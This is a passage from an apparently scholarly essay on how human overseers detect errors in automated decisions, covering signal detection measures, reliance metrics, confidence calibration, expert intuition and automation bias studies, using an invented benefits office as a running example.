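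Peh and colleagues describe over-reliance as a criterion that is wrong for the stakes. That fits an official who is 80% sure of an error and lets it pass to avoid paperwork, but not the overseer here, who misses 438 errors even with the best criterion. Telling this overseer to be more vigilant would move them to a lower row of the table, with more errors overall. A clearer screen or more time per file might raise their sensitivity, and if d′ rose from 1.53 to 3, the best criterion would leave about 213 errors instead of 472.

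If a missed error did ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the best criterion for the original overseer would catch about 318 errors and overturn about 1,120 right decisions, which is close to what they already do. Catching 60% of errors and overturning 10% of right decisions can be a bad mistake in one office and nearly ideal in another, so an auditor can't grade a criterion without knowing how much harm each kind of error does.

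Because the criterion is so strict, the figure of 62 depends on the far ends of the bell curves, where the assumption is weakest. Real errors are probably more mixed. If 100 of the 500 were absurd, such as a weekly rent of £80,000, a cautious overseer could catch those with almost no false alarms and do better than the table shows. An office should therefore use the calculation as a guide to the best criterion, and count actual errors before and after review.

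### What agreement rates and trust scores miss

Recording how often an overseer agrees with the machine is much easier than finding out who was right. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight report how often people agreed with the AI and eight report how often they switched to its answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was correct.

Two overseers can accept the same share of a machine's decisions and leave different numbers of errors. For example, two overseers of the 5% machine might each accept about 99% of its decisions. The one with the best criterion leaves 472 errors, while the other, who overrides 97 files picked at random, leaves about 587. An institution that sets a target for overrides to prove that its officials are paying attention would get more overrides from either overseer, and probably more errors too.

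A low enough agreement rate can still show that an overseer is adding errors. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove that if people accept less than a certain share of a machine's yes-or-no recommendations, their decisions must be less accurate than the machine's, however well they choose what to override. That share is twice the machine's accuracy minus 100%, or 90% for a machine that is right 95% of the time. The overseer with 1,250 overrides accepts only 87.5%, so an auditor could tell without checking any files that this review adds errors. Even if the overrides had included all 500 of the machine's mistakes, the other 750 would have replaced correct decisions with wrong ones. Above 90%, the rate shows only that the review could improve accuracy.

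Final accuracy is more informative, and 16 of the 22 studies report it, but people can reach the same accuracy by behaving very differently. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who accept half the recommendations of a machine that is right 70% of the time. They can't tell which recommendations are correct, so their accuracy is 50%. Two kinds of explanation each raise it to 60%. With one, people accept only 30% of recommendations, all of them correct, while with the other they accept 90%, and every override is a mistake. The explanations are equally good if judged by accuracy alone, but people in the second group have learned nothing about where the machine fails and would do better if they never overrode it.

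Questionnaires are an even weaker measure, because people's reports of their own reliance match their behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

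### Measuring changes of mind

When an official and a machine agree on a correct answer, the official may have relied on the machine or may have known the answer already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the two by asking people to decide first, then showing them the AI's advice and letting them decide again. From these pairs of answers they calculate two rates:

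- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

A perfect score is 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always gives in to the AI scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, and someone who never changes their mind scores the reverse. Researchers have quickly adopted this two-sided measure, and Raees and Papangelis count ten studies that use relative AI reliance.

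Schemmer and colleagues measured relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance in 200 people recruited online, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, while the other half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without highlighting and 38.9% with it (p = 0.05, so the evidence is borderline). Relative self-reliance was similar in both groups, at 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it. Average trust in the AI was also almost the same, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the difference in AI reliance.

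The researchers take the 71.9% as a sign that people were highly able to tell when the advice was wrong, but the rate at which people accepted correct advice casts doubt on that. Participants without highlighting switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 28.1% of the cases where it was wrong and they were right. They kept their own answer about equally often in both situations, as one would expect from people who could hardly tell good advice from bad. With highlighting, the switching rates were 38.9% and 30.5%, a small sign that participants could tell the difference. Neither group ended up significantly more accurate than it had been without advice.

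Read together, the two rates are a form of signal detection. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) make this connection explicit in *Beyond AI advice*, using data from ten collections of human judgements on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. Where people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Rejecting 80% of the bad advice would look like excellent vigilance on its own, but people also rejected 66% of the good advice. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are too poor at telling good advice from bad and also take too little of it.

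The measure has a serious gap when it is used to judge an overseer. Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the person's first answer matches the AI's, because nobody can tell from such a case whose judgement the person relied on. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states the same limit. Leaving these cases out is reasonable in a study of how people take advice. But if a blurred payslip leads both the official and the system to the same wrong answer, the error reaches the claimant and counts in neither rate. An official could score 100% on both rates while missing every error of this kind. The ordinary hit rate includes these errors, so an institution should report it as well.

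### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases?

Calling every accepted error over-reliance can lead to a contradiction. If a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, it seems they should have relied on it more. Yet most of that person's mistakes may have come from accepting the AI's errors, which suggests they should have relied on it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) resolve this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* by separating how often people follow the AI from the cases in which they follow it.

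They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, knows how likely each is to be right, and picks the better one. The difference between the two results has two parts, which an invented example can show.

Suppose an official and the benefit system disagree on 100 yes-or-no claims, so exactly one of them is right about each claim. Sixty claims depend on payslips, and the system is right about 54 of them. The other 40 depend on self-employed income, and the system is right about 10 of those.

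- The baseline is the result of always following whichever of the two is better overall. Always following the system gets 64 claims right, and always following the official gets 36, so the baseline is 64.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's result. Following the system on payslips and the official on self-employed income gets 54 + 30 = 84 right. Good judgement about whom to follow can therefore add at most 20 correct decisions.
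- The official actually follows the system on 50 of the payslip claims and 20 of the self-employed ones. If the choice within each type is no better than chance, this gets about 66 right.

The ideal decision-maker would follow the system on 60 claims, but the official follows it on 70. To isolate the effect of following it too often, Guo and colleagues calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do if they had to follow the system on 70 claims. This decision-maker would follow it on all 60 payslip claims and 10 of the others, and would get 79 right on average. Following the system too often therefore loses 84 − 79 = 5 correct decisions, a quarter of the possible gain of 20. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. The remaining 79 − 66 = 13 decisions, or 65% of the possible gain, are lost by following the system on the wrong claims, which they call discrimination loss.

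Each loss calls for a different remedy. A warning that the system is less reliable than it seems might lower the official's confidence from 70 to 60, but most of the loss would remain. Telling the official that the system handles self-employed income poorly would help more.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations brought no benefit because they made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. People and the AI together performed better than either alone, which many researchers would call success, but they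 achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

In another reanalysed experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by using their judgments. An institution could check the benchmark before it appoints reviewers. If the benchmark is barely above the baseline, human review can add almost no accuracy, however conscientious the reviewers are.

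The ideal decision-maker's performance is hard to estimate when every case is a different text, because researchers can't observe how often the AI is right in similar cases. The main results use an upper bound that in effect gives the ideal decision-maker hindsight about who was right, which may make real people look worse at telling cases apart than they are. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases. I am still wary of the exact size of a discrimination loss, but more confident that it was the larger of the two losses.

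### Finding out who was right

All of these measures require correct answers for at least some cases, but some require far more than others.

| Measure | What the institution must record | Which cases need a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether review removes more errors than it adds | Overrides | Overridden cases only |
| H, F, d′ and the criterion | The machine's output and the overseer's final decision | Overridden and accepted cases |
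| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | The overseer's first answer, the machine's output and the final decision | Cases where the first answer and the output differ |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | All of these, with details of each case and the value of each outcome | Enough cases of each type to estimate who is usually right |

An office that can check only its overrides can still detect some harmful review. If fewer than half of the overrides are right, and the two kinds of error do equal harm, the review is making things worse. But the office can't calculate a hit rate from overrides alone, because the missed errors are among the decisions the overseer accepted.

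Many institutions never learn whether the machine decisions their overseers accepted were right. Claimants appeal when a payment stops but seldom when they receive too much, so appeals rarely reveal overpayments that an overseer missed. Sometimes the decision itself prevents the institution from learning the answer. A bank that refuses a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so it can't score an overseer who accepted the refusal. Personal or ethical advice may have no agreed answer, which makes over-reliance harder to detect, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*.

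Where correct answers exist, a department can have experienced staff decide a random sample of claims again, without seeing what the machine or the official decided. This is slow when errors are rare. At an error rate of 5%, staff would have to redo about 2,000 claims to find 100 errors. A smaller sample leaves a lot of doubt. An official who catches 4 errors out of 10 could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, while 40 out of 100 narrows the range to about 30% to 50%. With few errors, a perfect score is also likely, and z(100%) is infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds a half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

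Planting errors is quicker, and Peh and colleagues do it in a test of how well job candidates work with an AI assistant. When they instructed the AI to include a falsehood in its draft, it refused, and sometimes revealed the plan by explaining why. So a program now inserts the errors after the AI has replied. It uses types of error that studies have found to be common in machine-written summaries, such as claims the source doesn't support. Peh and colleagues also recommend including surprising but true statements alongside the errors, because a test that counts only the errors people catch rewards them for suspecting everything.

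Planting also makes errors more common, and a sensible overseer will override on much weaker evidence when half the files are wrong than when 5% are. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate will therefore both be higher in such a test than in the office. Experiments often have the same problem. The AI in the hotel-review study was right about 86% of the time, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was right on exactly half, to have enough errors to study. In theory d′ carries over from the test to the office better than either rate does, as long as the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and the official tries equally hard in both. The department has to measure the criterion at the real error rate, so it should plant few errors and spread them thinly through ordinary work, even though it will then wait months for a usable number.

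It also matters who takes the test. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and about half of the studies acknowledged this as a limitation. Novices' scores are a poor substitute for testing the officials who will do the reviewing, on the kind of files they will see.

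## When is a person entitled to rely on their own judgement?

An official choosing between the machine's answer and their own is comparing how good they think the machine is with how good they think they are. John Lee and Neville Moray studied this comparison in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where operators could work the controls by hand or leave them to the automation. The researchers introduced faults and asked the operators to rate their trust in the automation and their confidence in manual control. Their 1994 article reports that operators generally used the automation when they trusted it more than themselves, and took over when they trusted themselves more.

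*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), the doctoral thesis on which the article is based, reports the same result. A statistical model of how trust and self-confidence changed over time, combined with each operator's individual bias, explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the automation. Models of this type also use a person's earlier behaviour to predict what they do next, so some of the fit probably reflects habit. Operators looked more often at automation they did not trust, which is sensible but means that an overseer learns less about a machine when they trust it more.

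Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found that higher trust and lower self-confidence went with more use of the automation, both when people managed a simulated warehouse and when they looked for hostile ships. The warehouse task had an easier and a harder version, but people were about equally confident in both and used the automation about equally often.

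An overseer can therefore go wrong by misjudging either the system's accuracy or their own. Suppose the benefit system gets 85% of a type of claim right and the official gets 80%. An official who thinks the system gets only 75% right will prefer their own answers, and so will an official who puts their own accuracy at 90%. Either mistake results in about five fewer correct decisions in every 100, but teaching officials how reliable the system is would help only the first official. Lee and Moray accordingly advised designers to make sure that operators' trust matches the system's ability and that their self-confidence matches their own.

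### Testing confidence against results

To test an official's confidence, a department can ask the official to estimate how likely each decision is to be right, and later check which ones were. It then groups the decisions by stated probability and plots the share of each group that were right, which gives a calibration curve. If the official is right on 60% of the decisions marked 60%, 90% of those marked 90%, and so on, the curve is a straight diagonal line. An overconfident official's curve runs below that line.

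The Brier score summarizes the same record in one number. For each decision, the department squares the difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome, which is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the average of these squares. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table shows three invented officials who each decide 100 claims and get 70 right.

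| Official | Stated confidence | Decisions that were right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all 100 claims | 70 | 0.25 |
| B | 70% on all 100 claims | 70 | 0.21 |
| C | 90% on 50 claims, 50% on the other 50 | 45 and 25 | 0.17 |

A's confidence is so inflated that it scores no better than saying 50% every time. B and C are both calibrated, but only C's confidence helps to decide whom to follow. If the machine gets 80% right in each half of C's claims, C is more accurate than the machine on the 50 claims marked 90% and less accurate on the rest. If C decides those 50 and the machine decides the others, together they get 85 of the 100 right, while C alone gets 70 and the machine alone gets 80. So someone less accurate than a machine overall can be entitled to rely on their own judgement in some cases, provided they can tell which cases those are.

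Many people resemble A. Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed the research in 1982 and found that people are usually overconfident about moderately or very difficult questions. In one of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, people guessed whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right about 53% of the time, barely better than chance, but their average confidence was about 68%. On easy questions, people are less overconfident and often slightly underconfident. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect.

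Part of the effect is statistical, because people's stated confidence contains random error, as Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu pointed out in 1994. Some answers are marked as 95% sure only because of that error, so the answers with that mark will be right less than 95% of the time even if people don't generally overrate themselves. But random error can't explain why people who are right 53% of the time are 68% confident on average.

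An overseer's confidence falls too little as cases get harder. An official with this tendency will override the machine too readily on difficult files, where their own judgement is weakest, and may defer to it too readily on simple ones. Patton's warehouse result is consistent with this tendency, since a harder task did not make people less confident.

In a discussion of clinicians' predictions, Ruscio (2000) notes that people often mistake inflated confidence, their own or others', for a sign of accuracy. Clinicians who believe strongly in their own judgement are less likely to use decision aids or keep up with research. A department that appoints its most self-assured officials as overseers may therefore get the ones least willing to learn from the machine.

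### When intuition deserves trust

Experienced people often can't say why a case looks wrong to them, and sometimes they are right anyway. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not describe how. Questioning them about particular incidents revealed a range of signs, some new to the medical literature.

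As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but his feeling of insight persisted.

Kahneman later wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) with Gary Klein, who had spent much of his career studying the successes of firefighters and other experts. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. The article treats skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a pattern from memory. Such recognition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A burning building usually gives signs before it collapses,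 and a fire commander sees the result within minutes. Political events decades away offer no such cues, and the article cites Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated experts forecast them no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Feeling certain is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, and much less on its quality. Several weak clues that all come from one source can therefore make someone very sure.

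A trivia tournament with AI teammates produced a similar effect. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) grouped 23 experienced quiz players into teams, each working with two AI agents. On some questions, the team gave its own answer, saw the agents' answers and then chose a final one. When the team's first answer was wrong and one agent agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Highly skilled teams were particularly susceptible.

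Much of a benefit claim follows regular patterns. Payslips have standard forms, and an official can learn to notice the oddities that forged ones often have. Future earnings from self-employment are much harder to predict. The official overseeing these claims also generally has less chance than a fire commander to learn from experience. An appeal may take several months, by which time the official has seen thousands of other files, and overpayments seldom lead to an appeal at all. Years of practice in these conditions may add little skill.

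People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early 20th-century physician who often had an intuition that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Similarly, if an official demands ten extra documents from every claimant they suspect, some honest people will give up, and the official may count each abandoned claim as a fraud detected.

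Experts are also often good at one part of their job and poor at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. For example, auditors may be good at judging unpaid invoices and much worse at judging signs of fraud. Similarly, an official who decides claims well may be poor at spotting a model's mistakes until they have seen many of them. Each update to the model may also change the mistakes it makes.

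The quiz players had better conditions. They could watch an agent answer, learn quickly whether it was right, and mute it for the rest of the game if it was losing them points. Eight of the nine teams earned more points per game by muting than they would have with their agents left on, and together these eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The teams' rate of wrong answers on the discussion questions also fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. Gor and colleagues had no comparison group without feedback, so the improvement may have other causes, but it is what we would expect under Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

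### The broken leg

Even an official with no special skill sometimes has information that the machine lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas, gave the standard example. A formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, but it doesn't take into account that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a cast. Anyone who knows about the broken leg should ignore the formula.

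Meehl generally favoured formulas, so his example is a concession. In almost all of the about 20 studies he reviewed, formulas were more accurate than clinicians, though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman and Klein cite a later analysis of 136 studies, most of them in psychology and medicine. Formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and people in 8, while the other 65 showed no difference.

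A statistical model can outperform the person it imitates, partly because it applies the same rules every time. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg modelled each of 29 clinicians from their own past diagnoses, and on new patients the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. A model of an official would likewise apply the official's own rules consistently, so an official who overrides it because a file "feels wrong" may be adding random error to a judgement that was sound on average.

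The broken-leg case avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on weighing evidence finely. The fact is nearly decisive by itself, the formula lacks it, and somebody else can check it. Suppose the benefit system stops a claimant's payment because £3,000 has arrived in her account. The official has a letter from her employer explaining that the money was a payroll error, and a bank record showing that the employer took it back the next day. The official should override the system, even if it is far more accurate than they are on ordinary claims. An official who overrides because the claimant sounded honest on the telephone has a much weaker case, since liars can sound honest too.

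Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. We would need records of real overrides to know whether other professionals do better. An official can guard against finding too many by checking whether the machine already had the fact that seems to justify an exception. If a claimant's irregular hours are in the data, the system has probably allowed for them, and an official who adjusts for them again counts them twice. A model that reads every document in the file leaves fewer facts for the official to add, though the file may not mention a telephone call.

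Some "broken legs", or important facts that a model lacks, affect thousands of cases at once. If Parliament changes the earnings rules in April and the department has not updated its model, an official who knows about the change has decisive information about every claim it affects. Kahneman and Klein want people to supervise algorithms partly because someone has to notice when conditions change.

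### Treating oneself as a thermometer

In most disagreements with a machine, the official has no information that the machine lacks, and the machine has the better record. Philosophers discuss a general form of this problem as higher-order evidence. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines this as evidence that bears on a person's rational capacities, their performance in forming beliefs, or the evidence they have. If an official uses payslips as evidence about claims, a report that the official misreads one payslip in four is higher-order evidence.

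In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, White (2009) asks whether people should treat their own beliefs like an instrument's readings. If a thermometer is right 80% of the time, its reading deserves 80% confidence, and on this view the same goes for a person's belief, however certain it feels. White observes that people who treat themselves this way can't reasonably trust their own convictions over someone else's unless they have a prior reason to think themselves more likely to be right. He discusses a rule to this effect without fully endorsing it, and suggests on probabilistic grounds that the problem may be less serious than it looks.

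Calibrationism is the view that a person's confidence should match their expected reliability. Expected reliability is the average of the person's possible levels of reliability, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, an official who thinks they are equally likely to get 90% or 60% of claims of a given kind right has an expected reliability of 75%.

In *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, Schoenfield (2015) explains the view with the example of a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns that the plane is at an altitude where lack of oxygen impairs reasoning, and that pilots get such calculations right only half the time there. Calibrationists think the pilot's confidence should drop to 50%, even if the calculation was perfect.

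Calibrationists add a principle called Independence, which requires people to estimate their reliability without using the reasoning in doubt. Without it, an overconfident pilot could reply, "I have done the calculation and there is enough fuel, so this must be one of the times I got it right."

The same argument applies to an official who disagrees with a more accurate machine. Suppose the machine is right on 90% of yes-or-no claims and the official on 75%, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 claims they will disagree on 300, and the machine will be right on 225 of those and the official on 75. Before looking at the details of a disputed claim, the official should therefore expect a 25% chance of being right. According to calibrationism, they should stay at 25% even after reading the claim and finding their own reasoning convincing. The reply "But I checked the payslip" has the same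 flaw as the cocky pilot's, because the official had usually checked the payslip in the 225 cases they got wrong too.

An official can rely on a broken leg without violating Independence if they use a more specific track record. Independence, read strictly, might seem to forbid this, since the official's belief that the employer's letter settles the matter is part of their reasoning. But if officials have been right in 45 of 50 past disagreements where they held a document the machine had never received, their expected reliability in the next such case is about 90%, and they can know this without trusting their reasoning about the new claim. An official can always invent a class of cases in which they are an expert, so a department should define the classes beforehand and count the results for each.

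If an overseer is 25% confident that the machine is wrong, overriding it is still the better choice when a missed error does more than three times as much harm as a wrong override. Calling the claimant may be worthwhile at a much lower level of confidence.

### Objections to calibrationism

Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, object that White's rule ignores the original evidence. They imagine an anaesthetist, Anton, who is choosing between two doses and correctly concludes that the evidence supports dose B. A hospital chef then confesses to putting mushrooms in Anton's breakfast that leave doctors right only 60% of the time. The chef is mistaken, but Anton has no way of knowing that. His colleague Anna has the same evidence and gets the same warning, but wrongly concludes that dose A is right. Under White's rule, both are fully rational if they are 60% confident in their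 own conclusions. Sliwa and Horowitz think this misses an obvious difference, which is that only Anton read the evidence correctly.

They also reject two ways of avoiding the problem. Anton could ignore the warning because his evidence does support dose B, but then he would have to conclude that he is immune to the mushrooms, which seems absurd. Or he could be highly confident that B is the right dose while doubting that his evidence supports it, which is an odd pair of beliefs. Their own principle, Evidential Calibration, requires people to respond correctly to the original evidence but allows them to be uncertain about what it supports.

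Schoenfield turns the objection into a dilemma. In one version of calibrationism, people's confidence in whatever they have concluded should match their expected reliability. This makes it too easy to be rational. Anyone who follows the rule and is very confident must have a high expected reliability, so their confidence counts as rational however badly they read the evidence. An official with an excellent record who mistakes a monthly payslip for a weekly one would be perfectly rational to be 90% sure of the result. Schoenfield accepts that some beliefs would still count as irrational under this version, but far too few.

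In the other version, people give that confidence to whatever the original evidence actually supports. Schoenfield places Sliwa and Horowitz here. Suppose an official who is right in 60% of a certain kind of disagreement has misread a file that supports the machine. They should be 60% sure that the machine is wrong if they start from their own conclusion, but 60% sure that it is right if they start from the evidence. The second answer is better for the claimant, but the official can't follow it as an instruction, because anyone who knew what the file supported would not have misread it. Schoenfield considers this version unmotivated and sketches a different solution. *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* (Ye, 2023) defends the calibrationist view at book length.

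These objections are about rational belief, and I don't think they undermine the rule as office policy. A department needs an instruction that an official can follow without already knowing the right answer, and "go by your record in cases like this" is such an instruction. Anton and Anna are hard to tell apart because they each face only one case. Over a year of cases, whoever reads the evidence better will get a better record, and will then be entitled to more confidence under the rule. Sliwa and Horowitz's point matters more for audits. An auditor who knows what a file supported should fault the official who misread it, even if the official's record justified their confidence.

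### Correcting people's confidence

If misjudging oneself leads to bad reliance, correcting the misjudgement should help. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 249 people who answered logical reasoning questions with advice from an AI. Participants who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little. A tutorial showing that the AI's advice could be wrong made people's estimates of themselves more accurate, and the overestimators then relied on the AI more appropriately. But the tutorial could make reliance worse for people who had underestimated themselves. A department would do well to check whether each official overestimates or underestimates their own performance before giving them all the same training.

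In *Who Should I Trust: AI or Myself?* (2023), Ma and colleagues modelled how each person made decisions to estimate how likely that person was to be right on a particular case. They combined this estimate with the AI's confidence to guide people towards whichever was more likely to be right, either openly or by changing how the AI gave its advice. In an experiment with 293 people, this led to more appropriate trust than using the AI's confidence alone. The method applies the thermometer idea, because it estimates a person's accuracy from their performance on similar cases and ignores how sure they feel about this one.

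A year later, *"Are You Really Sure?"* (Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of calibrating people's confidence in their own judgement: asking them to consider why they might be wrong, having them think of each answer as a bet, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence had matched their results. In a further experiment, calibrating people's confidence improved the joint performance of person and AI, though it made reliance more rational only in some respects. An official with calibrated confidence knows how often they are right, but as officials B and C showed, this is of limited use unless their confidence also varies from case to case.

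Working with a machine may also change how well officials know their own abilities. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (Fernandes et al., 2026), 246 people used AI on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points more than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. People who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. If officials likewise take credit for the machine's correct answers, a year of working with it successfully could make them too ready to overrule it.

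Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence the AI displayed, and that this could persist after the AI was gone. Telling people straight away whether each decision was right weakened the effect. To know how far to trust an official's judgement, a department should therefore record the official's answer and confidence before showing them the machine's answer.

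## Do overseers notice when the machine is wrong?

A machine can fail to report a problem, or it can recommend the wrong action. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick separated these failures in a 1999 experiment in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator. Each student followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, the student had to press the right button. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed instructions. The researchers told this group the aid was highly reliable but could be wrong, and that the gauges and map were always right.

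The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid missed about 41% of those six events, compared with 3% for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid displayed an instruction that contradicted the gauges or map, and students followed it about 65% of the time. Researchers call the missed events omission errors and the wrong actions commission errors.

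The evidence that the aid caused the omission errors is strong, because students with and without the aid faced the same events on the same gauges. The 65% figure has no such comparison, because students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow.

The aid still helped overall. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA with matching figures, gives an average of 88.7 correct responses out of 100 for students with the aid and 83.7 for those without. But the aid itself was right about 88 of the 100 events, so the students barely improved on it. They responded correctly to nearly 6 of the 12 events where it failed, but got about 5 of the other 88 wrong. Some of those 5 errors may have been slips of the finger rather than decisions to overrule the aid, but both lower the total equally.

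The students underestimated the aid. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They still relied on it too much, probably because the joystick took most of their attention and checking the gauges took effort. In a follow-up with 48 pairs and 48 people working alone, having a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error.

Professional pilots also make commission errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a false message reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. Afterwards, they said that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Someone who follows a wrong message may have skipped the check, seen the contrary evidence and dismissed it, or looked at the evidence without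 taking it in. An institution that only records whether its officials opened the right document will detect only the skipped check.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

The simulator's aid failed on 12 events in 100, but many overseers watch machines that fail far less often. Psychologists first studied how hard it is to catch rare events by having people watch for brief signals. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in even steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of these after the first half-hour. Someone who monitors an automated process has a similar job, because a warning may disappear before they look up.

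An official with a file on the screen can look at it again, whereas the signal in a vigilance experiment soon disappears. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts vigilance experiments with medical screening in the same way, since the medical image stays until the radiologist moves on. But people still miss rare targets in images that stay on the screen. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

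People are more likely to miss targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. Trained professionals are affected too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists radiologists and airport security officers, as well as drivers, who notice fewer road hazards when hazards become rare.

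Some of these misses may result from a sensible criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, examines the effect as a shift in the criterion. The overseer described earlier, with a d′ of 1.53 and the best criterion for the error rate, misses 88% of errors when 5% of the machine's outputs are wrong, but would miss only 22% if half were wrong. The miss rate quadruples as errors become rare, with no loss of skill or effort, because the overseer is avoiding wrongly flagging many correct decisions.

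In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. They concluded that people miss the rare ones mainly because their attention drifts. If that is right, much of the loss is in sensitivity, and overseers miss errors they could have caught without raising more false alarms. Low expectations and mind wandering could both cause misses, since a person who has stopped expecting errors has less reason to concentrate on the file.

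The errors an overseer needs to catch can be very rare, because few cases are positive and the AI misses only some of those. Breast cancer screening in North America finds three or four cancers in every 1,000 women. If an AI detected 90% of them, only about one mammogram in 2,500 to 3,300 would contain a cancer the AI missed. A radiologist who reads 50 mammograms a day would see one every ten to thirteen working weeks. In most experiments on detecting AI errors, the errors are far more frequent.

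### A machine that gets worse

Errors can become common when a machine breaks down. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had set its answers by hand. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

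The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so the physicians caught 58% of its errors there and accepted the other 42%. In the first block they did worse than the AI, which got 90% right. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct answers in that block, depending on how often they caught its one mistake.

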